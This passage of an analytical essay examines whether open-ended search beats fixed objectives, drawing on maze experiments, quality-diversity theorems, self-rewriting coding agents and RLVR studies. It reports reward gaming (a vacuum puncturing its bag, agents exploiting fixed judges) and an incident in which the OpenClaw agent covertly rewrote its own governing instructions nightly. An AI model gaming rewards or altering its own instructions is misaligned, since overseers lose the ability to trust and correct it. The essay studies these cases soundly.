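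*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) added two harder mazes and a new method, *surprise search*, which rewards robots for ending up somewhere unexpected. It groups each generation's endpoints into clusters and predicts where each cluster will move next by repeating the direction and distance of its move between the last two generations. Robots score higher the farther they end up from the nearest predicted points. Unlike novelty search, surprise search can reward a robot for returning to a place that earlier robots visited, provided the current trend did not point there.

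Each method had 100 runs per maze. On the second-hardest maze, objective-based search never succeeded, novelty search succeeded 85 times and surprise search 99 times. On the hardest, they succeeded 0, 48 and 67 times, respectively. A version of surprise search that compared robots with the current clusters instead of predicted ones succeeded 39 times there, so the predictions seem to have helped.

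People had designed all four of these mazes to be deceptive. Gravina and colleagues then had a program generate 60 mazes by adding walls at random, and ran each method 50 times on each maze. Novelty search succeeded more often than objective-based search in 40% of the mazes and less often in 15%. Surprise search did better than objective-based search in 56% and worse in 5%. On average, novelty search needed only about 10% fewer tests than objective-based search. Ignoring the goal still helped in these random mazes, but much less than in the mazes designed to be deceptive.

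### Pictures that nobody set out to find

Picbreeder was a website where people bred images. A small neural network drew each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its coordinates. Users saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the site produced variations on them. Users could publish their results for others to develop. One line of images went through shapes like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and became a convincing skull after 74 generations. The users who picked the earlier images weren't trying to make a skull.

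Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, set each of six Picbreeder images as the target of an automatic search. The search used the same algorithm and kind of network as Picbreeder, but a score for resemblance to the target replaced the users' choices. It recovered simpler images, though with much larger networks than necessary, and never recovered the more complex ones. All 20 attempts to recover the skull failed, each after 30,000 generations.

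Since the same algorithm had already produced these images, Woolley and Stanley conclude that making them targets caused the failure. In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley adds that a better measure of resemblance would make the problem worse. A donut looks nothing like a skull, so a more accurate measure would give it a lower score.

The study is strong evidence that resemblance to a distant target is a poor guide to reaching it. It is weaker evidence that searching without a target works better, because the two searches had different tasks. The users could stop at any image they found interesting, and there must be a vast number of those, while the automatic search had to find one image chosen in advance. A fairer test would ask a new group of users to breed images freely and see whether a skull turned up again, though that seems unlikely. Woolley and Stanley report that trying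 to breed a particular kind of image on the site, such as a flower or a butterfly, is futile.

The experiment introduced a target and also removed the people, who can recognize symmetry or the beginnings of a face. Some of the failure may come from losing their judgment rather than from adding the target.

For the argument about competition, it matters whether a developer wants to find something good or one particular thing. A developer who would be happy with any impressive result could learn from Picbreeder. But one who needs a treatment for a single disease has a specific target, as the automatic search did, and giving up that target would not obviously help.

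### Learning on other courses first

POET's obstacle courses allow a more direct comparison, because the target and the measure of success stay the same. As *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes, the system begins with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and then repeats three steps:

- It varies the existing courses, discards any new one that is far too hard or too easy for the current walkers, and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest.
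- It trains each walker on its own course. The reward is for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting and effort and a large penalty for falling.
- It moves a walker to another course if it scores higher there than the resident walker.

The researchers then trained new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, with five attempts per course, and this failed. The new walkers had the same kind of network, the same reward and the same course as POET's, but they hadn't learned on other courses first.

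This is good evidence that a detour can succeed where a direct approach fails, but it doesn't support dropping the objective. Although POET varies the tasks, every walker maximizes a reward whose formula never changes, and that reward also decides whether one walker replaces another. The POET paper criticizes an earlier method for having too little optimization. That method bred mazes together with robots that could solve them, but once a robot had solved a maze, nothing pushed it to improve.

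### Keeping the objective and changing the search

An experiment by Lehman and Stanley suggests that deception comes partly from how a search uses a score, rather than from the objective itself. They applied novelty search to the hard maze but described each robot's behavior only by its distance from the goal. The algorithm therefore used the same number as objective-based search, but it rewarded unusual distances instead of short ones. It solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for objective-based search and 39 for ordinary novelty search. The improvement over objective-based search shows that some of that method's failure came from always favoring the highest scorers.

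In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) go further and use only objectives. One of their tasks is the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit each of the board's 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares the knight visits before breaking a rule. This score is deceptive because a tour of 63 squares may look almost nothing like a complete one, so a search that has found such a tour may have to undo most of it.

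They divide the score into parts. With four parts, for example, each quarter of the board has its own count of up to 16 squares, and the four counts add up to the original score. They then choose parents by *lexicase selection*. For each choice, this method puts the parts in a new random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first part, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the parts run out.

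Suppose one tour covers 10 squares in each quarter (40 in total), and another covers 14, 3, 2 and 1 (20 in total). A search that compares totals always prefers the first tour. Lexicase selection picks the second whenever it compares the first quarter before the others, which happens 25% of the time. The second tour's good start can then survive long enough for later tours to build on it.

Boldi and colleagues compared this method with MAP-Elites, the most popular quality-diversity algorithm, which sorts candidates into cells by their behavior and keeps the best in each. Over ten runs of each method, lexicase selection found longer knight's tours than MAP-Elites when the score was split into 16 or 64 parts. It also reached the goal faster in a deceptive maze. Only the version that used the undivided score stayed stuck in the maze. Splitting the score into parts by time instead of place worked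 about as well.

The approach needs a score that can be divided sensibly, which is easy for squares on a board and harder for something like the value of a scientific theory. Quality-diversity algorithms generally explore better than it does when the task is to find many different behaviors and the score is not deceptive. Like novelty search, the approach keeps a variety of candidates, though it never measures variety directly. Boldi and colleagues therefore agree with Lehman and Stanley that stepping stones are essential, but they disagree about whether finding them requires giving up the objective.

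Lehman and Stanley reply to such proposals that NEAT already protects variety and still got stuck in the hard maze. But NEAT protects variety in the structure of the networks, and two very different networks can drive a robot into the same dead end. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is better than objective-based search. They suggest, among other options, using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an objective to improve it.

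### What the theorems establish

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) clarifies the role of the search method by mathematically comparing the running times of two algorithms that optimize the same fixed score. One is MAP-Elites. The other keeps the same number of candidates and changes them at random in the same way, but each new candidate replaces the worst existing one if it scores higher.

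The problem is to choose at most k of n items to maximize a score f. Adding an item never lowers f, but returns diminish, meaning that an item adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it. Placing sensors is a typical case, since a new sensor partly covers ground that others already cover. MAP-Elites has one cell for each set size from 0 to n, and each cell keeps the best set of that size found so far.

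According to the theorem, MAP-Elites finds a set of k items that scores at least (1 − 1/e), or about 63%, of the best possible score. The expected number of tests is at most a constant times n²(log n + k). No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general.

The proof divides the search into two phases. MAP-Elites first works down to the empty set, which takes O(n² log n) tests on average. After that, because of diminishing returns, adding some item always closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current score and the best possible one. Finding such an item takes at most about e·n(n + 1) tests on average. After k such additions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best score, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

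The second algorithm can get trapped. For example, 40 points on the left might each be joined by a line to all 70 points on the right, which makes 2,800 lines. The task is to choose 40 points that touch as many lines as possible. The 40 left points touch all 2,800, while any 40 right points touch only 1,600. Swapping one of those right points for a left point lowers the total to 1,591, and the total does not rise above 1,600 until the 11th swap. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring selections would have to make all 11 swaps at once. MAP-Elites also stores smaller selections, which score lower, and can build a better selection from those.

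For a family of problems like this one, Qian and colleagues prove that the second algorithm's expected time to get much beyond half of the best score grows exponentially with n. Their proof relies on a very unlucky start. The estimated probability of that start shrinks exponentially as n grows, but escaping from it takes so long that the expected time still grows exponentially. The proof therefore does not show that a typical run gets stuck.

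The theorem is also odd support for critics of objectives, because MAP-Elites succeeds here by imitating a standard method that pursues a fixed score as directly as possible. That method starts with nothing, keeps adding whichever item raises the score most, and has the same 63% guarantee.

*Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) proves a result that closely resembles the eleven-position example. Each candidate is a string of n zeros and ones, and its score depends only on the number of ones. A quality-diversity algorithm that keeps one string for each number of ones finds the best string in an expected O(n² log n) tests. This holds for every such score, including the notorious Trap function, which leads searches away from the best string.

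The guarantee depends on the archive sorting strings by the property that determines the score. Swapping the meanings of zero and one at some positions would break the proof. The designer must therefore know which differences between candidates matter, which can be as hard as knowing which score to use.

*Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (Dang, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) studies the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The best route to a nearby point can become part of the best route to a distant one, so one solution can be a stepping stone to others. The paper proves that quality-diversity search finds all the routes efficiently. Conventional algorithms already do this, and the aim was to understand the method rather than beat them. Rigorous analysis of quality-diversity search began only in 2022, and the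 results so far mostly concern classic problems with a well-understood structure.

### Too many ways to be new

Novelty is a useful guide only if the search isn't overwhelmed by new but useless behavior. If two measurements describe a behavior and each has 100 possible ranges, there are 10,000 combinations, and a computer can easily try them all. With twenty measurements and only 10 ranges each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and trying each one once at a billion tests per second would take more than 3,000 years. Herel and colleagues mention this exponential growth in the number of combinations as a problem for MAP-Elites.

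Novelty search does not have to try every combination, though. Lehman and Stanley tested this by recording each robot's position 200 times during its drive, which gave 400 numbers per robot. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently and without a significant slowdown. The walls ruled out most imaginable paths, each position had to be close to the one before, and small networks could produce only fairly simple movements. The difficulty of a search therefore depends more on the range of behaviors it can easily reach than on the number of measurements.

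They made that range much larger by removing two of the maze's outer walls. Robots could then drive off into empty space and stop somewhere new each time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 39 of 40 with the walls in place. Objective-based search did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. But the drop in novelty search's success rate suggests that the outer walls had given it much of its direction, by leaving few new places to go except deeper into the maze.

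*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* also reports that novelty search loses direction in very large or unrestricted spaces. Woolley and Stanley tried to solve this with a system in which a person picks promising robot behaviors from a set and can then ask for ordinary variations, novel descendants or optimization toward a goal. The person's choices guide the search without anyone having to define that guidance as a score. The system solved the original mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone.

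Many fields that AI developers care about are more like the maze without outer walls. The supply of new programs that do nothing useful, or new molecules that cure nothing, is practically endless. A developer who simply replaced an objective with a reward for novelty would probably get many of these.

### From mazes to a capability ceiling

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) suggests that searching for a fixed objective may ultimately limit what evolutionary computation, and even machine learning as a whole, can achieve. Its maze experiments do show that extra computation can be almost useless when a reasonable-looking score guides the search. On the hard maze, the results of objective-based search barely changed after the first 75,000 of 250,000 tests.

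They expect the same on a larger scale because the stepping stones to an ambitious goal are hard to recognize in advance. Scoring the robots by their distance from the goal along the corridors, instead of in a straight line, would remove most of the deception, but it requires a map of the maze. Scientists working on a hard problem usually have no equivalent of that map, so deception is plausibly common in research.

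However, the experiments do not show that novelty search remains effective as goals become more ambitious. In Gravina and colleagues' three hardest mazes, its successes fell from 93 to 85 to 48 out of 100, even though the two hardest allowed more than three times as many generations as the other. Objective-based search also declined and did far worse overall.

The systems were also tiny. The networks that solved the hard maze with novelty search had about 33 connections on average, while large language models have billions. The maze experiments can't show whether models that large get stuck in a similar way.

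Even severe deception would not impose a strict capability ceiling on a fixed objective. With unlimited computation, a search could test every possible candidate and keep the highest scorer, without getting trapped in a dead end or changing its objective. Deception can therefore limit particular search methods, but for fixed objectives in general it only raises the amount of computation needed. That amount could be astronomical, which for a developer would be little different in practice from a strict ceiling. But it depends on the search method, and archives, divided scores and training on easier tasks can all reduce it without changing the objective.

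## Whether any working system is free of objectives

Novelty search ignores progress toward a goal, but it still gives every robot a score and breeds from the highest scorers. Whether such a search is free of objectives depends on what one means, and there are at least three possibilities:

- *No target outcome*: nobody has described the result that the search should reach.
- *Changing targets*: the system always has a target, but the target changes as the system learns.
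- *No selection*: nothing favors one result over another.

Many working systems have no target outcome, and many others have changing targets. Search without selection is easy to build but achieves little. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, for example, choosing parents at random nearly always failed. Without selection, a helpful change is no more likely to survive than a harmful one, so improvements rarely build up. Tierra had selection even though nobody scored its programs, because a program that failed to copy itself left no descendants.

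Sheth and colleagues sometimes write as if open-ended AI had no objective in any sense. They say it has no explicit goal and none of the fixed reward that makes ordinary systems predictable. But they also give explicit pressure toward novelty as one reason for its unpredictability, and such pressure is a form of selection. They accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use and place current agents on a continuum between static models and open-ended ones.

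### Selection rules that designers choose

In novelty search, the designer's description of behavior determines what counts as new. If the description includes only a robot's endpoint, a new route to an old endpoint doesn't count. Other systems set a minimum standard, like POET's rule against obstacle courses that are far too hard or too easy. Such a standard only sorts results into pass and fail, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

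Search algorithms often satisfy handwritten rules in useless ways. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different patterns. Each pattern is new and the agent can learn it, but it never learns anything else. To prevent this, they ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting, since these models have learned from vast amounts of human writing.

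They tested this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The agent receives a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and earns one point for completing it. OMNI chooses the tasks in three steps:

1. It compares a recent average of the agent's success rate on each task with a slower-moving average. A large difference in either direction gives the task more weight, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.
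2. It tells GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which tasks the agent already does well, and asks which of the others are interesting.
3. It multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and then draws tasks at random according to their weights.

A boring task that was twice as likely to come up as an interesting one therefore becomes 500 times less likely.

The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible ones. They ran a similar experiment in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions like opening a door and picking up a key. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

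| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 |

OMNI's agent spent little time on boring tasks but still learned more tasks overall, presumably because learning to collect one piece of wood helps it collect seven.

The researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting. When they replaced the language model with their own list, the results hardly changed. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can reproduce a particular human judgment, which is useful when there are too many tasks for people to sort, but not that a system can do without such a judgment. The model's instructions even state that the "ultimate goal" is for the agent to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible.

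In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the agent in a simulated kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. GPT-4, a later model, proposed tasks such as slicing a potato and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded, so an AI system set both the targets and the rewards. The targets changed as the agent learned, but the instructions for choosing them stayed the same.

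### From the designer's wishes to the search's incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of objective, which helps to locate what is missing in such systems. In OMNI's case, the designer's *ideal objective* is an agent with a wide range of worthwhile skills. The *explicit incentives* of the search favor tasks that are learnable and that a language model finds interesting. The *agent's incentives* are whatever it comes to pursue after earning points for thousands of tasks.

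In directed search, designers usually translate the ideal objective directly into the explicit incentive. Someone who wants a program that recognizes tumors in scans can reward it for the share of scans it gets right. The translation may still be faulty. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its bag to collect the same dirt again. But because the reward concerns dirt, the designer has some idea of where to look for the fault.

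Ecoffet and colleagues expect the connection to be looser in open-ended search because the explicit incentive there is a guess about what will stimulate invention. A designer who hopes that competition for survival will produce intelligence has not written intelligence into the rules. The guess might be wrong, and small rule changes can have large, unexpected effects. They mention interventions in nature that went badly, such as a program to increase honey production that led to "killer bees", and the release of cane toads in Australia, which damaged wildlife without affecting the problem they were meant to solve.

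They also suggest an experiment that would connect the two levels more tightly. Researchers would train a controller that receives an exact statement of the ideal objective and sets the incentives of an open-ended search so that the search's products meet it. This system would have a stated goal at the top and a search without a target outcome underneath. Nobody knows how well it would work, and it would not help designers who can't state exactly what they want. But the proposal is coherent, so a system with a specified goal could use open-ended search as its method.

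### Whether maximizing a reward is enough

Some prominent researchers hold almost the opposite of premise 2. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. A squirrel might maximize how long it survives, and a kitchen robot how healthily its user eats. To do this well in a complicated world, an agent would need perception, social intelligence and many other abilities, so it would develop them without a separate objective for each.

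*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues against using a single number as the reward. Suppose the kitchen robot can cook three meals. One scores 10 for health and 0 for taste, another scores 0 for health and 10 for taste, and the third scores 4 for both. Its user may prefer the balanced meal, but no weighted average of the two scores will rank it first. If health has weight w and taste has weight 1 − w, the balanced meal always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

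The designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores, which is still a single number and does select the balanced meal. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent some preferences, such as an absolute priority of one goal over another. They also argue that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost immediately when the user's priorities change, because it has information that an agent shown only the total lacks.

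Their argument from biology uses two of the levels above. Evolution has a single objective, reproductive fitness, but the organisms it produces have many, including food, water and company. These objectives also work on different timescales, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. Vamplew and colleagues therefore want agents with more objectives, not fewer, though they agree that a single reward could be enough for some abilities, such as acquiring knowledge and imitating others.

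Sutton's older *reward hypothesis* concerns goals rather than intelligence. It holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which this is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, as a consequence, a reward cannot represent goals that are incomparable or that have no common measure. For example, no reward function can represent the attitude of someone who cannot rank a life devoted to music against one devoted to science, yet does not consider them equally good.

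A more basic objection is that the 2021 thesis may not predict anything, because any behavior maximizes some possible reward, such as one that gives a point for exactly that behavior. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says its defenders keep repeating that reward is enough without offering specific evidence. *Reward is not enough* (2022) concludes that reward maximization neither explains what we observe nor provides a helpful framework for studying intelligence.

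On this weak reading, the thesis is a way of describing intelligence and is compatible with open-endedness. The introduction to an interview with Sutton in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) supports this reading to some extent, since it presents the thesis as a claim about how to *understand* intelligence. But Silver and his coauthors also recommend reward maximization as a route to general AI. They presumably expect that a designer could write down a fairly simple reward, leave it unchanged, and get general intelligence from a rich enough environment. If that intelligence could become superhuman, the thesis would contradict premise 3, and anyone who accepted premise 1 would have to reject premise 2.

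Evolution can be accurately described as maximizing a fixed objective or as searching without a target outcome. The rule that organisms with more surviving offspring become more common stays the same, but it doesn't specify any particular organism as the goal. What succeeds also keeps changing, because an organism's environment includes other evolving organisms. Real disagreement arises only over particular cases, such as whether a given reward in a given environment will keep producing new abilities or eventually stop doing so.

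### A coding agent that rewrites itself

A program that rewrites its own code might seem a good candidate for a system without a fixed objective. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

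Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. The model itself never changes. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, partly by benchmark score.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
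3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, the system discards it.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n), where α is the share of benchmark tasks it has solved and n is the number of working children it already has. This product is 0.5 for an agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no children. After nine children it falls to 0.05, about the same as for a childless agent that solves only 20%. Weak agents therefore get a chance once the strong ones have had many children. The researchers call the second factor a novelty bonus, though it depends only on the number of children and not on how unusual the agent is.

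The two benchmarks were SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects, and Polyglot, which consists of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to view and edit parts of a file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The language models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

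Comparisons with weakened versions of the system are more relevant to premise 2. The Polyglot figures here come from a 50-task subset, so the full system scores higher than it does on the whole benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
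| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call the version without an archive "without open-ended exploration". It barely improved on SWE-bench, and it scored 14.0% on the Polyglot subset, the same as the first agent. But this version is a poor stand-in for a search that pursues a fixed objective, because it builds on the latest working agent even if that agent scores worse than its parent. One bad change can therefore harm every later agent. A sensible search for a high score would at least go back to the best agent so far.

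The version that always builds on the highest scorer does that, and it fell short of the full system by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. That gap is a fairer estimate of what the system gained by also building on lower-scoring agents. The gain is still considerable, and it fits the earlier evidence about stepping stones, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents. It also seems too large to be noise, as three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

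However, the comparison did not hold spending constant. One run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while runs without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each.

These comparisons show the benefit of using a fixed objective less greedily. They don't show what happens when a system gives up its objective, because the same benchmark judged the agents in all four versions. The benchmark also sets an end point, since an agent that solved every task could no longer become a parent, and no later agent could score higher. The researchers recognize this limitation and suggest that a future version could change the tasks along with the agents, so that self-improvement would no longer depend on a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes".

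A narrow objective produced some broader abilities. The best agent from the SWE-bench run attempted no Polyglot tasks during the search but later solved 28.9% of them, about twice as many as the first agent. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, raising the score from 20.0% to 24.5%. With newer or different language models, the best Polyglot agent beat the first agent by only about one percentage point.

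### The same comparison outside coding

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. This would not work for an agent whose task was writing poetry, because getting better at poetry would not help it edit its code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the system rewrite both the part of its program that performs the task and the part that plans improvements.

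They tried this on two tasks at once. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives the median test score over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

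| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The archive again made a significant difference, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The wide intervals indicate that some runs without an archive did much better than the median. The first agent's score of zero in paper review is also misleading. That agent failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. As in the earlier system, the version without an archive always built on the latest agent, which made it a weak baseline.

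The robot task contains a small example of deception. Using the robot's height as the reward in training led to a test score of 0.348, slightly below the median for the rewards that the full system wrote. With most of those rewards, the robot learned to jump instead of just standing tall. Height was therefore not quite the best thing to reward in training, even though the test measured height. But people chose that measure, and it determined which reward functions counted as good.

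*Hyperagents* defines open-endedness as continual invention without a fixed objective, but its experiments use fixed tasks and evaluation methods. The main experiments also use a fixed rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not established unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. They kept these parts fixed partly for stability and safety.

### Letting the standard change

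Some newer systems change how they judge results. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys 31 works on agents that improve themselves and related methods, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as an attempt to address the mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. The system judges an agent by the success of all its descendants instead of by its own score. An unimpressive agent with excellent descendants would then count as valuable, as critics of objectives want stepping stones to, even though the benchmark has not changed.

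*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) goes further and searches for better evaluators as well as better agents. It criticizes the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* for using a fixed standard of evaluation. Agents can reach the top of a fixed benchmark, exploit the biases of a fixed judge, or find ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) mentions a similar system, Escher-Loop, in which agents improve themselves and other agents against a benchmark that keeps changing.

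These systems fit the description "changing targets" better than the earlier ones. But a search for better evaluators still needs some basis for preferring one evaluator to another. If an evaluator could be selected just for giving the current agents high marks, scores would rise without the agents improving. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* mentions this danger of drift in models that supply their own rewards. It also mentions a related method that checks its changing standards against known correct answers. Such a check is a fixed reference, though a much less restrictive one than a benchmark used as the only standard.

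People can also select results using their own judgment, without writing down a criterion. EURISKO, a program that Lenat developed after the Automated Mathematician, could modify its own rules of thumb for solving problems. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), EURISKO's success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Picbreeder's users similarly picked the images they liked. Neither program contained a score for the final product, but both depended on people to judge what was worth keeping.

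### What is left of premise 2

The systems differ mainly in what they hold fixed.

| System | What guides the search | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Difference from other behavior | Which behavior counts as new |
| OMNI | Learning progress and a language model's judgment of interest | The tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark score and number of children | The agent's code |
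| *Hyperagents* | Scores on training or validation tasks and number of children | The agent's code, including how it plans improvements |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Evaluators that are part of the search | The agents and their evaluators |

Under premise 2, a system held to a fixed objective cannot be open-ended. If "fixed objective" covers every unchanging rule of selection, then novelty search, OMNI and arguably biological evolution are not open-ended, even though they are the standard examples of open-ended search. A defender could accept this and say that nothing so far has been truly open-ended, but could then no longer cite history as evidence that open-ended search achieves great things.

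The premise remains plausible if "fixed objective" means only a particular outcome that a system can reach. But this definition doesn't distinguish systems with specified goals from open-ended ones, because a developer can specify a goal too broad to complete, or replace a goal that stops being useful.

Developers therefore have to decide how narrow an objective should be, how easily it should change and who should be able to change it. One company might give its research agents a fixed set of problems for a month and then have its staff write harder ones. Another might let the agents write the new problems themselves. Both companies' agents would always have objectives, and those objectives would change. The second company might progress faster, since its agents would not have to wait for staff to write new problems, but it would have less control over what they were learning to do.

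Such control can lapse. In an incident that Sheth and colleagues report, an autonomous agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behavior. People noticed the resulting change in behavior only two weeks later.

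## Whether systems trained on fixed objectives show a ceiling

Today's strongest AI systems are large language models, which get most of their ability from two training objectives that developers set in advance. If fixed objectives put a ceiling on capability that is low enough to matter, these models should be approaching it.

### Predicting text and earning rewards

The first objective is to predict text, and training on it is called *pretraining*. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how prediction error is measured, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives "chocolate" a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The average error over a large body of text is the *pretraining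 loss*, or log-perplexity. Pretraining lowers this loss and produces a *base model*.

The second objective is to earn rewards on tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a math or programming problem and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.

A common version, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. It makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, so GRPO reinforces a correct attempt three times as strongly as it discourages a wrong one. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that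 problem.

In both cases the scoring rule stays the same while the model trains, but the tasks are less fixed. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) reports that leading AI companies buy thousands of simulated work environments from firms that hire experts to design the tasks and the criteria for success. Developers thus keep adding tasks while using the same kind of reward.

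### More reliable on fewer problems

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* They asked whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches a model to solve problems that its base model cannot, or only makes it more reliable on problems that the base model already solves occasionally.

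A model's first-try score isn't enough to answer this, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on the first try and look incapable of solving it. Yue and colleagues therefore used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

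The two scores can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, a model faces only two problems:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far better on its first try, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 difficult math problems and tested it on 821 others.

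| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the test problems, the first-try score nearly tripled, while coverage fell by about five points (roughly 43 problems). Most of the first-try gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the coverage loss came later.

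The pattern held for several families of models, for code and for problems with images. On one set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read one base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 they found at least one solution with sound reasoning.

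They attribute this to limited exploration. In Go, reinforcement learning can start from random play and keep improving. Language has so many possible sequences that a model starting from scratch would almost never earn a reward, so RLVR has to start from a base model that is already likely to make sensible attempts. But the base model rarely tries unfamiliar approaches, and because they usually fail, training suppresses them.

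This is close to what critics of objectives mean by deception, but two other results suggest that the fixed reward is not the whole cause. Coverage improved slightly when the model made 32 attempts per problem in training instead of 8, with the same reward. It improved much more under *distillation*, which also has a fixed objective, since the model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

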